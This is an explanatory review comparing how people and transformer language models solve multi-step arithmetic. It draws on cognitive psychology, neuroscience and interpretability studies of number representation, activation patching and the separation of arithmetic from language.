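# Do humans and language models solve multi-step arithmetic by similar internal mechanisms?

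## The question and the methods used to study it

People and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both work out that 47 + 38 − 29 = 56. Psychologists have studied how people do it for decades. More recently, computer scientists have begun to trace how the models do it by recording and altering their internal activity. The two have similar mechanisms if they use similar representations and operations to get from the problem to the answer. The answer alone cannot show whether they do, because several quite different procedures produce 56.

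One route is retrieval, producing an answer from memory without computing it. Most adults remember that 7 + 8 is 15, but hardly anyone remembers that 47 + 38 − 29 is 56, which is one of 729,000 problems of the form a + b − c that use only two-digit numbers. It is harder to rule out in advance that a model trained on a large part of the internet has stored some whole problems.

Another way to solve a problem is to use a template, which psychologists call a schema. It is a stored pattern for a type of problem, with slots for the numbers and a plan for solving it. Someone who recognises "start with a, gain b, lose c" knows to add the first two numbers and subtract the third. Another template, for subtracting any number ending in 9, is to subtract the next multiple of 10 and then add 1, so 85 − 29 becomes 85 − 30 + 1. In both cases the template provides only the plan, and the solver still has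 to do the arithmetic.

A procedure is a sequence of operations that does the arithmetic. To solve 47 + 38 − 29 by the school procedure, the solver works column by column. First, 7 + 8 is 15, so the solver writes 5 and carries 1, and 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, which makes 85. To subtract 29, the solver borrows a ten, takes 9 from 15 to get 6, and takes 2 from the remaining 7 to get 5, which makes 56. The 85 is an intermediate result, which the solver has to keep while subtracting 29.

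Real solvers may mix all of these. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the options with 5 + 7. A person can retrieve 12, count on seven times from 5, or break the sum into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12. Counting and breaking up the sum are both procedures, but a person who breaks it up may well retrieve the answer to 5 + 5. Solvers can also use heuristics, partial rules that each narrow down the answer without determining it. Since 7 + 8 − 9 is 6, the answer to the longer problem ends in 6. Since 50 + 40 − 30 is 60, the answer is near 60. The number nearest to 60 that ends in 6 is 56. We therefore need to ask whether a solver retrieves or computes each part of a problem, rather than the problem as a whole.

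### What "similar" can mean

In 1982 the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. Its algorithm may add decimal digits column by column, starting with the lowest and carrying as needed, and its physical parts may be gears or transistors. A child with a pencil can use the same algorithm on entirely different hardware. The choice of representation also limits the choice of steps, since Roman numerals, for example, can't be added column by column as decimal digits can.

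Any two solvers that reliably get problems like 47 + 38 − 29 right compute the same function, so they are similar at the computational level. Humans and language models certainly differ at the implementation level, since brains consist of cells and language models run as matrix multiplications on computer chips. The dispute is mostly about the algorithmic level, where similarity is a matter of degree. Two solvers might both compute 85 first and then subtract 29, but get the 85 in different ways. They might represent numbers similarly but combine them differently.

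Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to both people and models, but acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. This affects how to interpret measurements made inside a model. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer models from the inside, at the implementation level. On that view, such a measurement is direct evidence about the model's parts, as a brain scan is about the brain's, and a researcher still has to infer the algorithm from them.

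### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, single digits or groups of digits. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds to these vectors. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and adds its output back. A layer's output stays there unless a later layer removes it.

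Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, always from earlier in the text to later. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms the information at a single position, without access to the others. If h is the residual stream at some position, and a and m are the contributions of attention and MLP there, then for layer number l

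h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l).

GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 such layers. After the last one, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run, called a forward pass, yields one new token. The software then adds the token to the text and starts another pass.

Suppose the text is "47 + 38 − 29 =". The three numbers occupy different positions and the model must produce its answer at the last position, so attention heads must bring information about the numbers together. If the model computes the intermediate result, 85, it has to hold it in a residual stream. The model has the same number of layers for easy and hard problems, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in one forward pass. It can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its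 answer. Once it has written "47 + 38 = 85", later passes can read the 85 back. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The question of how a model solves such a problem therefore covers both the computation within a forward pass and the written steps, which may work differently.

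Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Google's PaLM, Alibaba's Qwen and early versions of Meta's Llama give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split longer numbers into three-digit chunks starting from the left. In 1234 + 567, for example, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and neither chunk covers the same place values as 567.

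A model with a token for 56 has to produce that answer in one forward pass, while a model with single-digit tokens produces the 5 in one pass and the 6 in the next. Tokenization also affects what researchers can conclude. If a model receives numbers digit by digit and processes them that way, the input format alone may explain the processing. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, therefore concentrate on models such as Llama 3 8B, which represents 347 as a single token, so any digit-wise processing must have arisen inside the model.

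### Evidence from people

Measuring response times is the oldest method, and it assumes that more steps take more time. Someone who counts up from 5 should take longer on 5 + 7 than on 5 + 2, in proportion to the extra counts, while someone who recalls both answers from memory may take no longer. But a response time includes reading, choosing a strategy and typing as well as calculating. An average over many trials may also mix people who counted with people who remembered, and theorists with opposing views can often derive the same increase in response time as the numbers get larger.

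Errors help identify a solver's algorithm because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. If the problem is 47 + 38, an answer of 75 looks like a forgotten carry, 715 looks like writing down the full 15 instead of carrying the 1, and 84 or 86 looks like a slip in counting. But a single wrong answer usually has more than one possible explanation, and adults make few mistakes on the easy sums that interest psychologists most. Even two solvers that match closely in both response times and errors can work differently.

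Researchers also use self-report studies, in which participants say after each problem whether they counted, broke the sum up or just knew the answer. These reports are limited by people's access to their own thinking, and people may notice little of a process that takes half a second. Cragg and colleagues also point out that people tend to solve easy problems by retrieving the answer from memory and hard ones by counting, so comparing retrieval trials with counting trials partly means comparing easy problems with hard ones. The no-choice method avoids this by telling participants which strategy to use. It measures what each strategy demands, but doesn't show which one people would have chosen.

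Dual-task experiments test whether a calculation needs working memory, the limited capacity to hold and update information during a task. Participants do sums while a second task loads that capacity. If they get worse at the sums, the two tasks presumably compete for working memory. But doing any two things at once makes people worse at both, so the experiment needs a control. In the visual version by Cragg and colleagues, boxes above and below the sum turned red one at a time. In the control condition, participants clicked when one particular box turned red. In the memory condition, they watched for a pattern across the sequence, which meant keeping the last few items in mind and updating them. Only the additional drop in performance in the memory condition, compared with the control, counts as evidence of working memory. That drop still does not identify what the person was holding in memory,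 which might be a number such as 85, a carried 1 or a running count.

Brain recordings are the most direct way to observe the mechanisms people use for arithmetic. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and shows roughly where activity changes over seconds. Electrodes on the scalp measure timing in milliseconds but locate activity only vaguely, while electrodes in the brains of surgical patients can record single neurons. All of these methods are correlational, so activity that varies with the size of a sum may play no part in computing it. Neuroscientists can test for a causal role in animals with optogenetics, which uses light to control selected neurons, but they have no equally precise method for a person doing arithmetic.

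### Evidence from models

Researchers with full access to a language model can record every number in it, change any of them and run the same problem again. Ku and colleagues note that many companies don't release the weights of their leading systems, so outsiders have this access mostly for openly released models. Response times are much less useful for studying models than for studying people, since a forward pass goes through the same layers for 2 + 2 as for 47 + 38 − 29.

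A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a quantity out of the model's internal activity. If a probe can recover 85 from the residual stream at the equals sign, information about 85 is present there, but this does not show that the model uses 85 or has even computed it. If linear probes can read 47 and 38 from the stream, another linear probe can produce 85 by doing the addition itself. Early decoding, also known as the logit lens, requires no new training. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applies the model's own final output step to the residual stream after each attention and MLP module to get interim predictions for prompts such as 75 + 16 − 48. This method misses any number that the model holds in a form other than that of an output token.

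To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene on its internal activity. In activation patching, they replace part of the activity on one input with activity from another. For example, 47 + 38 − 29 = 56 and 47 + 31 − 29 = 49. A researcher runs the first problem and stores the output of one MLP layer at the last token, then runs the second problem with the stored output in place of the layer's own. If the prediction moves from 49 towards 56, the layer carries something that matters for the difference between the two answers.

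Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, turn the shift into a score, the indirect effect. Write r for the result that belongs to the stored activity (56) and r′ for the result of the problem actually running (49), P for probabilities in the ordinary run and Q for probabilities after the patch. Then

IE = ½ [ (Q(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − Q(r′)) / Q(r′) ].

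If the patch raises 56 from 1% to 41% and lowers 49 from 90% to 30%, the two terms are 40 and 2, and the score is 21. Most of that comes from 56's low starting probability, so the score is better for ranking components than as an absolute measure.

A high score doesn't show whether the component carries the result or only the input numbers. To distinguish the two, Stolfo and colleagues use pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a component matters when the result changes but hardly matters when only the inputs change, it carries information about the result.

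Ablation means switching off part of a model and checking whether it still answers correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes between setting the part's activity to zero, to its average, to a random value, and to its value on some other input. The choice matters because a zero may put the model in a state that it never enters in normal use. The model may then fail for that reason alone, which makes the part look more important than it is. Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes backup components that contribute little until a researcher disables the part they duplicate, and then compensate for its loss.

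Patching and ablation can disagree for the same reason. Suppose a model holds 85 in two places, either of which can determine the answer on its own. Patching either one changes the answer, but ablating only one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this result for an idealised model, in which a component can be sufficient even though no single component is necessary. The activity transplanted by patching may also not fit its new context, and a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for four kinds of evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler substitute circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new prompts. If a model has backups, the ablation requirement will be hard to meet by ablating one component at a time.

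Patching and ablation work best when the researcher already knows which parts of the model to test. Attribution graphs help find those parts by mapping which internal features drive an output on a given prompt. Single neurons in a model often respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a substitute for the MLP layers made of "features", units that a person can often label and only a few of which are active at once. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node adds to the next. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

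The graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output as the model by different means, just as a model may reach the same answer as a person by different means. On a test set of prompts, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues make the outputs match exactly on any one prompt by adding correction terms, which appear in the graph as unexplained "error nodes". The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information about the 38 reached the last position but not why an attention head moved it there. To check a graph, the researchers strengthen or suppress groups of features in the original model and see whether the effects go the way the graph predicts. They find the predictions reasonably accurate a few layers later and much less accurate after many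 layers.

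## How people and models represent numbers, and whether arithmetic is separate from language

To add 47 and 38, a person or model must first represent each number internally. Either could represent the written number 47 as a rough size, as the digits 4 and 7, as the words "forty-seven", or in several of these forms at once. A rough size is enough to estimate 47 + 38 − 29, but not to get exactly 56.

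### Numbers in the human mind

In 1967 the psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer timed adults as they picked the larger of two digits. They found a distance effect: people answered faster the further apart the digits were, so 2 and 9 took less time than 8 and 9. The usual explanation is that people convert the digits into positions on a mental number line, where each position is blurred and overlaps its neighbours. Remembering that 9 is larger than 8 would not obviously cause the delay. The effect also occurs with two-digit numbers. In 1990 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people whether numbers were larger or smaller than 65. People took longer over 71 than over 79, although the 7 in the tens place is enough to answer both.

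The blur also grows with the size of the numbers. People find 8 and 9 harder to compare than 2 and 3, even though both pairs differ by one. One way to model this is to place each number n at the position ln n, so that the distance between a and b depends on their ratio:

d(a, b) = |ln a − ln b| = |ln(a/b)|.

On a natural logarithmic scale, 2 and 3 are about 0.41 apart, 38 and 47 are 0.21 apart, and 8 and 9 are only 0.12 apart. Another model spaces the numbers evenly, but its noise grows in proportion to their size. The two models predict nearly the same behaviour, so it is hard to distinguish them using response times and errors.

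People can use this approximate magnitude code without having words for the numbers. In 2004, the linguist Pierre Pica and colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no words for numbers above five. The participants could approximately compare and add sets of dots far larger than the numbers they could name, but they failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

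Recordings from single neurons suggest why people estimate quantities imprecisely. In 2018 Esther Kutter, Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial temporal lobe of surgical patients who were doing simple calculations with dots or numerals. Some neurons were tuned to a particular number of dots. A neuron tuned to three would fire most for three dots, less for two or four, and even less for numbers further away. Different neurons responded to numerals, and their tuning was less graded, which may help explain why people can treat numerals as exact. These recordings are correlational, so they don't show that the patients used these neurons to calculate.

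Dehaene argued in 1992 that adults represent numbers in three codes: a magnitude code for approximate size, a verbal code for number words, and a visual code for strings of digits. In this triple-code model, people translate between the codes depending on the task. They compare numbers in the magnitude code, recall memorised facts such as the times tables in the verbal code, and work through multi-digit problems in the visual code.

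The model predicts that exact and approximate arithmetic depend on language to different degrees. Dehaene, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues tested this in 1999 by training Russian–English bilinguals on a set of sums in one of their languages and then testing them in both. Participants were slower to give exact answers in the language they hadn't trained in, but the language made no difference when they only had to estimate. This fits the idea that people store exact sums in a verbal form. However, the participants had just memorised these sums, so the result doesn't show that people also rely on words when they work out a new sum column by column.

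People also seem to use a digit code, processing tens and units separately even when only the tens matter. Hans-Christoph Nuerk and colleagues found in 2001 that people compare 42 and 57 faster than 47 and 62. The difference is 15 in both cases, but in 47 and 62 the smaller number has the larger units digit. The delay is hard to explain if people represent each whole number only as a single blurred position.

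### Number codes inside models

Researchers have found both magnitude and digits inside language models, but in an unfamiliar format. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) recorded GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for each number from 0 to 360, all of which are single tokens for that model. They used a Fourier transform to split the activity into regular waves and found that waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 dominated. The activity also contained a component that rose roughly linearly from 0 to 99, then jumped at 100, possibly because GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

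They combined the line and the waves in one formula. For a number a, they approximate the residual stream as h(a) = C · B(a), where C is a matrix that they fit to the recordings and B(a) is a list of nine terms: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They added the period of 100 partly because that wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Each pair is a point on a circle, which a travels round once every T numbers. With a single period, and the linear term as height, the numbers wind upwards in a helix. With four periods the shape is harder to picture, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalised helix.

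Take the period of 10. Each step of one turns the point by 36°. Counting from 0 to 47 takes it through 4.7 turns, and the leftover 0.7 of a turn is 252°. The number 38 is 3.8 turns, which leaves 288°. The coordinates are therefore

47: (cos 252°, sin 252°) = (−0.31, −0.95)

38: (cos 288°, sin 288°) = (0.31, −0.95).

Every number that ends in 7 has the same coordinates as 47 on the period-10 circle, so this circle encodes only the units digit.

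| Period | 47 (cos, sin) | 38 (cos, sin) | What the circle distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | odd from even |
| 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | remainder after division by 5 |
| 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | units digit |
| 100 | (−0.98, 0.19) | (−0.73, 0.68) | position between 0 and 99 |

In principle, the period-100 circle alone could identify any number below 100. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would turn 47 into 46 or 48. Neighbours are 36° apart on the period-10 circle, which makes the units digit much easier to read but doesn't show the tens. Used together, the first circle gives the approximate value and the second gives the units digit. This format also suits addition, because adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 47 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°. These add up to 540°,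 or one and a half turns, which is the position of 85.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J relies on the helix. They ran the model on a sum, replaced the activity at the first number with the helix's approximation of the activity for a different number, and measured how much this raised the model's raw score for the answer to the new sum. At the best layer, the nine-term helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity for that number. An approximation of the same size made with principal component analysis raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in the number raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the residual stream hurt performance about as much as removing all the activity at that position. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such causal effect.

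These interventions make the helix the best-supported account of how these models represent numbers for addition. Helical codes also appear in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The general-purpose summary did better than the helix on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, or solving x − a = 0, so the helix probably leaves out some structure.

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes to read a number's value from a model's internal activity, then pushed that activity along the direction the probes had found. In the best range of layers, the model's answer became larger 73% of the time, far more often than under their null intervention. This is causal evidence that the direction encodes size, but because any larger answer counted as a success, it doesn't show that the direction encodes an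 exact value.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained circular probes to read out a number one digit at a time, and compared base 10 with other bases from 2 to 2000. In base 10, the circle for the units digit is the helix's period-10 circle, and the circle for the tens digit is a stepped version of the period-100 circle, with one position for each tens digit. The evidence that models represent numbers this way comes mainly from the probes. Levy and Geva also intervened on the model by reversing a digit's position on the circle, which should turn a 7 into the 2 opposite. But they multiplied the reversed signal by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. An effect that needs so much amplification is weak evidence about what the model does in normal use, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe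 the causal results of both groups as limited.

Other models seem to represent numbers in much the same way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Input embeddings are the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. The researchers checked whether pairs of tokens that were similar in one model were also similar in another. The models agreed much more on numbers than on other tokens, though some Phi models matched less well. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest wave frequencies for numbers. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count at which agreement was perfect, so the perfect agreement is less impressive than it sounds, but random tokens showed no comparable agreement at that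 count.

They also built a probe out of sine waves and trained it on numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its accuracy on numbers that weren't in its training data was above 90% in most of the layers they tested. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on others, except the first and last. When a model split a long number into several tokens, the probe could also recover the preceding chunk from the last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for chunks further back.

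All of this evidence for a shared code comes from comparisons and probes. In a separate experiment, Štefánik and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the wave pattern of the right answer when the model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong. With the best strength of push for each layer and model, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The waves can therefore influence the model's answer, although the experimenters had to supply the right one.

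### How far the codes match

People and models overlap most clearly in how they represent magnitude. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge looked for the distance effect in a version of GPT-3 that newer models have since replaced. They measured confidence instead of response times, defining it as the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When they asked directly which number was larger, GPT-3's confidence was too high for any effect to show. They then made the task harder by stating the values of x and y and asking whether x was less or greater than y, with 120 variations for each pair of numbers. In this version, confidence rose with the distance between the numbers.

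GPT-3 differed from people in some respects. Adding the word "hundred" made it more confident, although 200 and 300 should be as hard to compare as 2 and 3 if its confidence depended only on ratios. The distance effect was absent for letters of the alphabet and reversed for months, with GPT-3 more certain about adjacent months than distant ones. Shaki and colleagues also found that GPT-3 showed the SNARC effect, the association of small numbers with "left" and large ones with "right". They left open whether GPT-3 had developed such effects on its own or imitated them from human text. A model could learn to associate small numbers with "left" from human text without having anything like a mental number line.

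A later behavioural study suggests that models respond to more than magnitude. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers, then tried to predict the ratings from two measures. One was numerical distance on a logarithmic scale, much like the formula for human comparisons. The other was edit distance, the number of characters one has to change, insert or delete to turn one string into the other. For example, 100 and 900 are one edit apart, while 99 and 100 are three edits apart. Numerical distance alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone for about 21%, and the two together for 73%.

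The balance depended on the notation. In base 10, numerical distance explained 43% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and edit distance explained 36%. In the less familiar base 4, the figures were 30% and 43%. The ratings don't measure the model's internal representations, so we can't tell from them which representation produced them. They do show that a model may treat 100 and 900 as similar because the strings look alike. Digits also affect people's comparisons, as the delay for 47 and 62 shows, but that delay comes from the values of the units digits, not from how alike the strings look.

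The linear term is the part of the models' helix most like the human number line, and it matters least for addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark left it out and kept only the circles, the effect of their transplant fell only from 7.21 to 6.83. This doesn't mean that magnitude is irrelevant, because the period-100 circle still carries rough size. But most of the effect comes from the circles, and the distance effect gives no reason to expect circles in people, since 1 and 9 are close together on the period-10 circle but far apart on a mental number line.

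Decimal notation is a partial human counterpart to the circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark compare it to a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The units digit of a written number repeats every ten, and people use it when they calculate. They also know which numbers are odd and even. So people have much of the information that the period-2 and period-10 circles encode. But we lack evidence that they store it in the same form, with 9 next to 0 and each digit a fixed angle from the next. They may just as well store a separate symbol for each digit.

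The periodic code that models use for numbers has no known match in people. Nobody has established that people's brains represent 7, 17 and 27 alike because they lie ten apart. Brains do use periodic codes for things other than numbers. Grid cells, neurons that fire at regular intervals as an animal moves through space, come in groups with different spacings, and the brain can combine these groups to work out a position, much as the helix combines its circles. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues found signs of a grid-like code in brain scans of people navigating a space of abstract concepts.

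### Language and arithmetic in the brain

Adults can still calculate after severe damage to their grammar, even though people learn number words and times tables by speaking them. In 2005 the neuropsychologist Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere and severely impaired grammar. The men had some trouble with number words but could still calculate. They could even solve problems with brackets, which require working out one part of an expression before another, so whatever they used to do this was not badly damaged along with their grammar for sentences. Language models learn arithmetic from text, so one might expect them to do it with the same components that handle grammar.

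Brain imaging also suggests that arithmetic is largely separate from language. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano review several such studies in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026). Maruyama and colleagues found in 2012 that nested arithmetic expressions mainly engage regions at the back of both hemispheres rather than the language network on the left. Marie Amalric and Dehaene found that mathematical thinking consistently engages a network around the intraparietal sulci, two grooves towards the top and back of the brain, with little involvement of the classical language regions. In professional mathematicians, this network responded to mathematical statements whether they were easy or difficult, and whether the mathematicians retrieved the relevant knowledge or computed it.

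It is less clear how specific this machinery is to mathematics. Other neuroscientists assign arithmetic to the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that also supports logic, understanding computer code and many other demanding tasks. Arithmetic is also not completely separate from language. Tomoya Nakai and Kazuo Okanoya reported in 2018 that processing an arithmetic expression can affect how people process a sentence with a similar structure, and vice versa. The bilinguals' slower exact answers are further evidence of a link. People may learn and store some arithmetic through language without needing the language network to calculate, which would reconcile these findings. However, the evidence from the three patients applies only to adults who had learned arithmetic before their injuries.

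### Language and arithmetic in models

Kisako and colleagues tested for a similar separation in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose ten tasks that separate the skill being tested from the way the problem is written. The model calculated 2 * 1 + 3 in one task and "two times one plus three" in another. In a third, it was given the same expression in digits but only had to spell it out in words. The language tasks included choosing "are" to follow "The keys on the cabinet", choosing the right pronoun, and naming the category that roses belong to.

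For each task they used 500 pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They scored each connection between the model's components for its effect on the answer, and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit for that task. They then counted how many connections two circuits had in common. They also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. To do this, they ran the model on a clean input but replaced the activity on every connection outside the circuit with activity from the altered input. If m is the model's preference for the correct answer, the circuit's score is

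F = (m(circuit) − m(altered)) / (m(clean) − m(altered)).

If m is 6 on the clean input, −4 on the altered input and 1 with only the circuit intact, then F is 0.5, which means the circuit has restored half of the difference.

The circuits for calculating in digits and in words overlapped more than most pairs did, and they performed similarly on the other tasks. The circuit for spelling out an expression was quite different from the circuit for calculating it. The similarity between circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols, and shared vocabulary can't explain it. Arithmetic and language circuits each did poorly on the other's tasks.

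Kisako and colleagues also designed two tasks to make shared circuitry as likely as possible. One asked which operation comes first in an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5, and the other asked for the key word in the innermost phrase of a sentence. Both require the model to find structure in a string, but neither task's circuit could do the other task. The researchers found no sign in models of the interaction that Nakai and Okanoya had reported in people. However, they considered only the first token of each answer, and one pair of circuits was less clearly separated than the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do a fair amount of calculation. They attribute this to surplus connections in a circuit of fixed size, and the overlap shrank when they used the smallest circuit that restored 85% of the difference.

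In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) study six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They group the tasks by the human brain network they expect each to engage: eight language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (nine on arithmetic, the rest on logic and code), nine on the physical world and nine on social situations. For each task, they score individual neurons in the MLP layers. Given a pair such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, a neuron scores high if its activity differs between the two sums and the model's answer is sensitive to that difference. They keep the top 0.1% for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 neurons depending on the model.

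Overlap here is the number of neurons two tasks share, divided by the number that either uses. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top neurons in the first case and about 6% in the second. Even 3.0% is far above the 0.05% expected from neurons picked at random across the model, so the domains are distinct but not fully separate. The contrast shrinks as more neurons are counted. Same-domain overlap was 5.4 times cross-domain overlap among the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times among the top 5%.

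Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and set those neurons to the activity they would have had on the altered version of the problem. When the neurons came from a formal reasoning task, accuracy fell by 32.0 percentage points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 points on tasks outside that domain. When they came from a language task, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks outside language.

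These drops partly reflect the choice of intervention, since activity from the altered problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one of the six models, Han and colleagues compared this with setting the same neurons to their average activity. The drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop outside it from 2.7 to 0.6. The drop was still larger within formal reasoning, but the model could often answer correctly without the neurons identified as critical.

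Both studies found that models largely separate arithmetic from language, even though the studies examined different components, tasks and models. The agreement isn't exact, because Han and colleagues report no figure comparing arithmetic alone with language. They also scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, so they would miss components that help to read "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five" at earlier positions, where language and arithmetic seem most likely to overlap.

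Studies disagree more about whether models have a single language network separate from arithmetic. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, also found little overlap between circuits for grammar and word meaning and circuits for broader tasks. But the language circuits also overlapped little with one another, whereas the human language network handles many aspects of language together. An earlier study, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024), found units whose removal severely impaired language, but found specialised reasoning networks in only some of the models. Han and colleagues found that their four domains were separate in all six of their models. They also tested GPT-2, a small early model that fails most of the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the other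 domains, but the kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. Differences in the models' abilities may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

The human networks are in different areas of the cortex, while the models' neurons for each of the four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons are also common in the early layers.

A model could also have separate components for arithmetic that work differently from a person's. To calculate 6 + 2 * 5 by the rules taught in school, a person first has to notice that the multiplication takes priority. In the models that Kisako and colleagues studied, one circuit calculated such expressions and another found the first operation, but neither could fully do the other's task. The researchers suspect that the models don't treat finding the order of operations as a step in the calculation, and may instead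 combine several terms at once, from memory or with heuristics.

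## How people answer simple sums: memory or fast counting

Adding 47 and 38 column by column requires single-digit sums such as 7 + 8 and 4 + 3. People are slower and less accurate on these sums when the numbers are larger. Almost every study of mental arithmetic finds this problem-size effect, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about its cause. Most think adults remember these answers and take longer to recall the ones for larger numbers. Others think adults count so fast that they don't notice.

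### From counting to remembering

In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first graders on sums no larger than 5 + 4. A child can solve 2 + 4 by starting at the larger number and counting "5, 6". If every count takes equally long, the response time for a + b is

T = t₀ + k · min(a, b),

where min(a, b) is the smaller of the two numbers, k is the time per count, and t₀ covers everything else, such as reading the sum and saying the answer. The smaller number predicted the children's times better than anything else Groen and Parkman tried, and each extra unit added about 410 milliseconds (ms). They concluded that the children were counting up from the larger number. The exceptions were ties, sums of two equal numbers such as 3 + 3. Children answered these quickly whatever their size, presumably from memory.

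Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but only by about 20 ms per unit. Silent counting takes about 125 ms per number, so adults could not have been counting as the children did. Groen and Parkman inferred that adults retrieve the answers from memory, and that retrieval takes equally long for every sum. To explain the 20 ms slope, they suggested that adults sometimes fail to remember the answer and count instead. If this happens on a fraction p of trials, and each count takes as long as a child's (410 ms), the average slope is 410p ms. A slope of 20 ms requires p to be about 5%.

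This argument depends on the assumptions that nobody can count faster than they can talk to themselves and that the size of a sum doesn't affect how long it takes to remember the answer. Supporters of retrieval later gave up the second assumption, and supporters of counting rejected the first.

### Retrieval from a network of facts

Occasional counting explains part of the problem-size effect, the tendency for larger sums to take longer. In 1996 Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues asked adults how they had solved each sum. Apart from ties such as 4 + 4, participants reported remembering the answer to more than 80% of sums up to 10 but only 47% of larger ones. However, response times also rose with size when people said they had remembered the answer, so a retrieval theory has to explain why some facts take longer to recall than others.

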